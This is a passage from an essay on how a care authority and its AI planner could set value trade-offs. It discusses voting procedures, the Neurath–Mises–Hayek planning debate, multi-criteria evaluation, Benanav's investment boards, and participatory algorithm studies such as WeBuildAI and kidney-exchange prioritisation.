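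Hare's rule, prospectism, permits an option if it has the highest average utility under at least one way of completing the preferences. This is very close to E-admissibility and has the same weakness in a series of choices, because the planner may use one completion to swap A+ for C and another to swap C for A. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, refines the rule to use all the completions together and reports that this avoids a money-pump objection to the original. A planner that keeps Hare's rule can still avoid being money-pumped by remembering which options it has passed up.

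## Who sets the trade-offs, and how they are revised

Suppose the care authority has ten members. Four rank the plans A, B, C; four rank them C, B, A; and two put B first. If each member proposes a weight on life-years, the first four might propose 0.8, the next four 0.2 and the last two 0.5. The average is 0.5, and at that weight A and C tie and B scores lowest. If each member votes for one plan, A and C tie again, with four votes each. But if the members vote on the plans in pairs, B beats both A and C by six votes to four.

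The members' opinions are the same each time, so the result depends on how the authority combines them. Choosing that procedure is therefore part of designing the objective. When there are no correct weights to check a procedure against, people have to judge it by other criteria, such as who takes part, what they know and whether they can revise the decision later.

### Neurath, Mises and Hayek

Economists argued about this a century ago, when some socialists proposed replacing markets with a plan. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought planners should compare plans in kind, by their effects on people and materials, without converting those effects into money or hours of labour.

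In 1928, Neurath gave the example of choosing between saving coal and saving human effort. Someone who expects people to make better use of water power or the sun's heat may burn coal freely to spare the workers, while someone who fears that later generations will freeze may prefer to use more labour and leave the coal in the ground. Neurath saw no unit that could measure both plans. He wanted experts to draw up several complete plans so that people could choose among them politically.

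Ludwig von Mises attacked planning in kind in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). A builder can make a railway with many combinations of steel, machinery and labour, all of which have other uses. Market prices let the builder compare these combinations. If the state owns all the means of production, nobody trades them, so they have no market prices. Mises concluded that planners could not then tell which combination was least wasteful.

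Mises accepted that prices leave some things out. If a hydroelectric plant spoiled a waterfall, the accounts would show the loss only if fewer tourists came. He thought people could weigh the waterfall's beauty directly against the plant's net cost in money. His main objection was therefore about comparing steel and machinery, and it doesn't show that goods like beauty or independence need a price.

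Friedrich Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner has all the necessary facts. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and people may be unable to write it down. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and people who use tin economise, though hardly any of them know about the mine.

Computers have changed the debate in some ways. The economist Wassily Leontief described how industries depend on one another with an equation that Fernández Salguero uses in his simulated planner:

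x = Ax + d

Here x is the total output of each product, A is how much of each product industries use to make one unit of another, and d is what remains for people to use. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and producing a tonne of coal takes a fifth of a tonne of steel. To leave 80 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal for people to use, the economy must produce 100 tonnes of each, because the mines use 20 tonnes of the steel and the steelworks use 50 tonnes of the coal.

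A computer can solve this for thousands of products, which would have let Neurath's experts prepare many more plans in physical units. But the 80 and the 50 are inputs to the calculation, and more computing power doesn't help anyone choose them.

Computing power weakens Mises's argument more than Neurath's. Kantorovich's linear programming yields shadow prices without a market, so a planner with an agreed objective can work out which use of steel is less wasteful. But because these prices depend on the objective, they can't settle the disagreement in Neurath's example about coal and labour.

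Hayek's argument is harder to answer with a faster computer. Sales records and sensors give planners facts that nobody could have collected in 1945, but people can misreport what they need, and some knowledge exists only after someone has tried a new product or method. Residents may know things about their own independence that the authority's records omit, which is a reason to involve them in setting the objective, whether or not the authority uses a market.

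### Strong and weak comparability

Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill returned to Neurath's position in *Weak Comparability of Values as a Foundation for Ecological Economics* (1998). They distinguish two views:

- **Strong comparability** holds that a single comparative term, such as "better overall", ranks all the options, with or without a common unit.
- **Weak comparability** holds that people can compare options in several respects and choose rationally, even if no single term ranks them all.

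Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—1*, quotes Martinez-Alier, who wrote that people can rationally compare decisions on different scales of value without a common unit. For example, the authority's members can agree that A is better for health and C is better for independence, discuss how bad each shortage would be, and settle on B.

Weak comparability explains how such a choice can be rational, but doesn't identify which choice to make. Munda later developed a procedure for this, called social multi-criteria evaluation. In outline, it goes as follows:

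1. Find out which groups the decision affects and how much power each has.
2. Learn what they want, through interviews, discussion groups and surveys.
3. Develop the options and the criteria with their help.
4. Make a table of how each option performs on each criterion.
5. Make another table of how each group judges each option.
6. Combine the criteria into a ranking.
7. Check whether the ranking survives changes to the weights and assumptions, and discuss the results with the groups.

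Keeping the two tables separate prevents a criterion from counting for more just because a large or powerful group favours it. For the care authority, the table of groups might look like this:

| Group | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously ill residents | Very good | Acceptable | Bad |
| Residents who need help at home | Bad | Acceptable | Very good |
| Relatives who provide care | Bad | Good | Good |

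The figures for life-years and people at home didn't show that relatives would probably join the second group in opposing A, or that B is the only plan that no group calls bad.

For the ranking in step 6, Munda prefers weights that express importance over weights that act as exchange rates. The method compares the options in pairs and adds up the weights of the criteria on which each one is better. Suppose health has a weight of 0.4, independence 0.35 and liberty 0.25. In the earlier example of a circular ranking, P then beats Q on health and liberty, with 0.65 of the weight. Q beats R on health and independence, with 0.75, and R beats P on independence and liberty, with 0.6. The method breaks the circle by picking the ranking with the most total support. That is P, Q, R, with 0.65 + 0.75 + 0.4 = 1.8, and it overrides only R's win over P, the weakest of the three results.

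This method ignores how large the differences are, which is a problem when there are few criteria. If the authority counts only health and independence, with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the plan with the most life-years always wins. Plan F would beat plan A by gaining one more life-year, even though it keeps nobody at home. The authority would need a floor or many more criteria to rank its plans safely this way.

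### Benanav's investment boards

Aaron Benanav of Cornell University has recently used Neurath's ideas to design a whole economy. Benanav (2025), in *Más allá del capitalismo—2*, the Spanish edition of an essay for *New Left Review*, proposes to keep markets but stop firms from accumulating profits. People would buy things with credits, firms would pay one another in points, and nobody could exchange one for the other. Since firms couldn't save points to invest, public bodies would decide which projects to fund:

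- The whole population would divide the points between five areas. In one illustration, public services and goods for individual consumption get 25% each, associations get 20%, and administration and future development get 15% each.
- An Investment Board for each sector, such as health care or transport, would choose among proposals from firms. Its members would represent workers, consumers, communities and technical experts.
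- Coordination Committees with fixed terms would handle changes that involve many sectors, such as ending the use of fossil fuels.
- Evaluation Committees, with members drawn by lot, would check what firms and projects had achieved.

A board's staff would grade the proposals, mainly to check their costs, but wouldn't combine the benefits into a score. The members would then debate and vote. They could fund several compatible projects, and would use a simple majority when only one could go ahead. Representatives who thought a proposal would do serious long-term harm could start a veto process. If the proposal was blocked, its supporters could revise and resubmit it.

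Benanav leaves several choices open, including whether voters should elect the boards by sector or nationally, and whether the experts should have votes. He rejects drawing lots for the boards themselves, because he thinks people should be able to campaign for a future they believe in and remove representatives who fail them. He also departs from the economist Pat Devine, whose similar proposal aims for consensus. In Benanav's account of that model, activity in a sector stops when its members can't agree, whereas his own boards would vote and carry on.

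In *Socialism After AI*, published in The Ideas Letter, the writer Evgeny Morozov objects that people form their values partly by using a technology. Nobody deliberated in advance about what chatbots would mean for teaching or friendship, and people's views are changing as they use chatbots. Morozov concludes that a board has no stable standpoint from which to judge such a technology. He would prefer many experiments by cities, cooperatives and social movements. He also argues that Benanav's economy still has a single higher criterion, that every decision must go through the right democratic procedure.

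Benanav replies in *A Real Political Economy of Technology*, published in The Ideas Letter, that his boards would choose between rival projects without first settling values or weights, and people would work out what they valued by seeing the results. Schools could try existing AI tools without asking anyone. But if a new system for a whole district needed 20 to 30 million points out of an annual education budget of 100 million, it would displace other projects, and someone would have to choose between them. Morozov, in *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, denies misreading Benanav and points out that he had credited him with the view that values evolve.

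Benanav has the better argument about scarce resources, since even people who fund many experiments have to decide which ones to fund. Choosing projects directly also lets people pick a plan like B, which no weighting of the two raw figures selects. Morozov's point about changing values is still a good reason to start with small trials and make large projects reversible where possible.

The objection that voting is itself a single criterion seems weaker. A vote doesn't measure how much of some overarching good each plan contains, so it isn't a common measure in the way that profit is. But the vote is final, and a majority could use it to neglect a minority. Benanav answers that everyone should first have a minimum of basic rights, services and income, which the boards take as given when they choose.

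Nobody has run an economy like this, so there is no evidence about how well the boards would choose. *Beyond capitalism* (Benanav, 2026) proposes introducing it through a series of reforms, each of which would shift the balance of power and make the next one possible. People could then at least observe one institution at work before they depended on all of them.

### Experiments with affected people and the public

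Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tested public involvement on a much smaller scale in *WeBuildAI* (2019), working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers deliver surplus food to local organisations. Sending food to a nearby organisation saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve poorer people.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. Each participant repeatedly chose which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as the distance, the local poverty rate and how recently each had received food. The researchers trained a model on each participant's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, then pick whichever represented them better, the model or the rule.

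For each new donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients. The program then gave each recipient points for its place in each ranking and recommended those with the highest totals. The participants also discussed how much influence each group should have.

When the researchers applied the algorithm to past donations, it sent food to needier areas than the staff had, without longer journeys. Participants generally felt that their models represented them and that the process was fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had made decisions. The study was small and covered only one charity. Awarding points for rank also has a weakness, because adding an option nobody should choose can change the winner.

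A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. In the simplest case, two patients swap donors. Often several sets of swaps produce the same number of transplants, and the exchange's algorithm has to pick one. Rachel Freedman and colleagues studied this choice in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020).

The researchers first asked members of the public which features of patients should matter. They then described patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem or skin cancer in remission). Another group of respondents chose which of two such patients should get a kidney. The researchers fitted a score s to each type of patient, using the formula:

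chance of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 = s1 / (s1 + s2)

If 80% of respondents favour one patient over another, the first patient's score is four times the second's. The algorithm used these scores only to break ties between sets of swaps with the same number of transplants. In simulations, patients with low scores received a kidney less often, while the total number of transplants stayed the same.

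Putting the number of transplants first limited the scores' influence, but they could still decide which patients went without. The respondents were members of the public recruited online, so the study did not show what rules kidney patients would set for themselves. The formula also combines conflicting answers into a single scale. If one in five respondents believes that drinking should never affect treatment, their answers raise drinkers' scores only slightly. WeBuildAI preserves more of the disagreement because it keeps each person's model separate until the final vote.

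Respondents who compare two patients at a time can't see how their answers would affect a whole waiting list. The simulations in the liver-allocation study showed policy makers these effects, and a public panel could use similar simulations before approving a set of priorities.

### Following the norms of a role

Some AI researchers doubt that preferences are the right thing to collect. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on these norms. An AI care planner would then follow standards like those for a good care manager rather than try to maximise the sum of everybody's preferences.

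*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) extends this concern to institutions. An AI system can do exactly what a company wants and still harm people if the company has the wrong goals. In the paper's example, more of what a user cares about is lost at each step. The user wants meaningful connection, a recommendation system measures this as engagement, the company counts daily users, and the market rewards quarterly revenue.

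Proponents of "thick models of value" argue that a preference ordering records what someone chose but not why, so it treats choices driven by addiction, social pressure and considered values alike. They also find plain-text statements of values inadequate, because vague principles can fail in new situations. Thick models would represent the reasons behind a value and its links to other values. For example, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and has little interest in living as long as possible.

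If the care authority recorded why the members chose C and gave the planner those reasons, the planner would be less likely to apply the same exchange rate where they were absent. Edelman and colleagues also point out that people could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so choosing the questions already requires some view of what people value. That choice affects the results, as in the kidney study, where the scores could reflect only the three features in the descriptions.

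Proponents of thick models acknowledge that these models are still mostly theoretical and that few working examples exist. Wang raises the more basic difficulty that the norms of a role can conflict in ways that leave the options incomparable. For example, a good care manager respects residents' decisions and also protects them from harm. If a resident who often falls insists on living alone, these duties conflict, and a description of the role may not settle which should give way.

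Norms can still narrow the problem. A good care manager wouldn't deceive the resident or cut off their help to force them to move, so the planner can rule out such plans without weighing anything. The role may also determine who decides. If the resident understands the risk, the norm may be to let them choose, even if nobody can tell whether living alone is better for them. These norms don't help with A, B and C, where the authority has to divide one budget among many people.

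### Capture, inconsistency and delay

A small group can capture a procedure without controlling any votes. Suppose the members form three equal groups, which rank the plans A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In majority votes between pairs, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the chair puts A against B first, A wins and then loses to C. If the chair starts with B against C, A is the final winner, and if the chair starts with C against A, B is. The chair can therefore choose the winner by choosing the order. Arrow's theorem implies that changing the voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind, but the authority can fix the order by lot or publish the results of all three votes.

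The people who prepare the options have similar power. If the staff never put B on the list, the members can choose only between A and C. Benanav would let outside groups help develop proposals, and his randomly chosen evaluators would be harder to influence in advance than a permanent committee. The evaluators would still depend on information from the firms they were judging, much as the English health service depended on hospitals' own waiting-time records.

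Separate boards can also waste resources. Suppose the housing board rejects a project that would keep 20 people at home for a million points, while the health board approves one that keeps 5 people at home for the same amount. If the projects are otherwise alike, moving the points would keep 15 more people at home. Finding this waste doesn't require an exchange rate between goods, but it does require someone to compare the two boards' decisions. The Ideas Letter piece has each board assess its own projects as a portfolio, which wouldn't catch waste between boards. A coordinating committee, or a planner that searched all the proposals together, would have to catch it.

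Decisions can also be inconsistent over time. Successive majorities might swap A+ for C and then C for A, the same losing swaps that a planner can make. A record of the plans given up would help here too, if the authority published it and required a new majority to explain choosing any plan worse than one on the record. Requiring an explanation is better than forbidding such changes, because the members may have learned something since the first vote.

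How much time participation takes depends on what people decide. If 20 residents meet for two eight-hour days to set a policy, they spend 320 hours. Spread over 10,000 later decisions, that is about two minutes of residents' time per decision. If the same residents spent ten minutes on every decision, they would need more than 33,000 hours. So it makes sense for people to set the policy and for the planner to apply it, with a way for residents to appeal in unusual cases.

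The policy will need revising, but Edelman and colleagues warn that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades while technology changes much faster. The proof that updating a proxy helps also assumes that people update it before the world has changed much. An authority could set a regular date for review and hold an earlier one if a floor became much harder to meet, appeals rose sharply, or the planner proposed something unlike any plan the residents had considered. The authority has to follow some policy during the review, and if it keeps the old one, people who benefit from that policy can gain by prolonging the discussion. A deadline for the final vote would limit that advantage.
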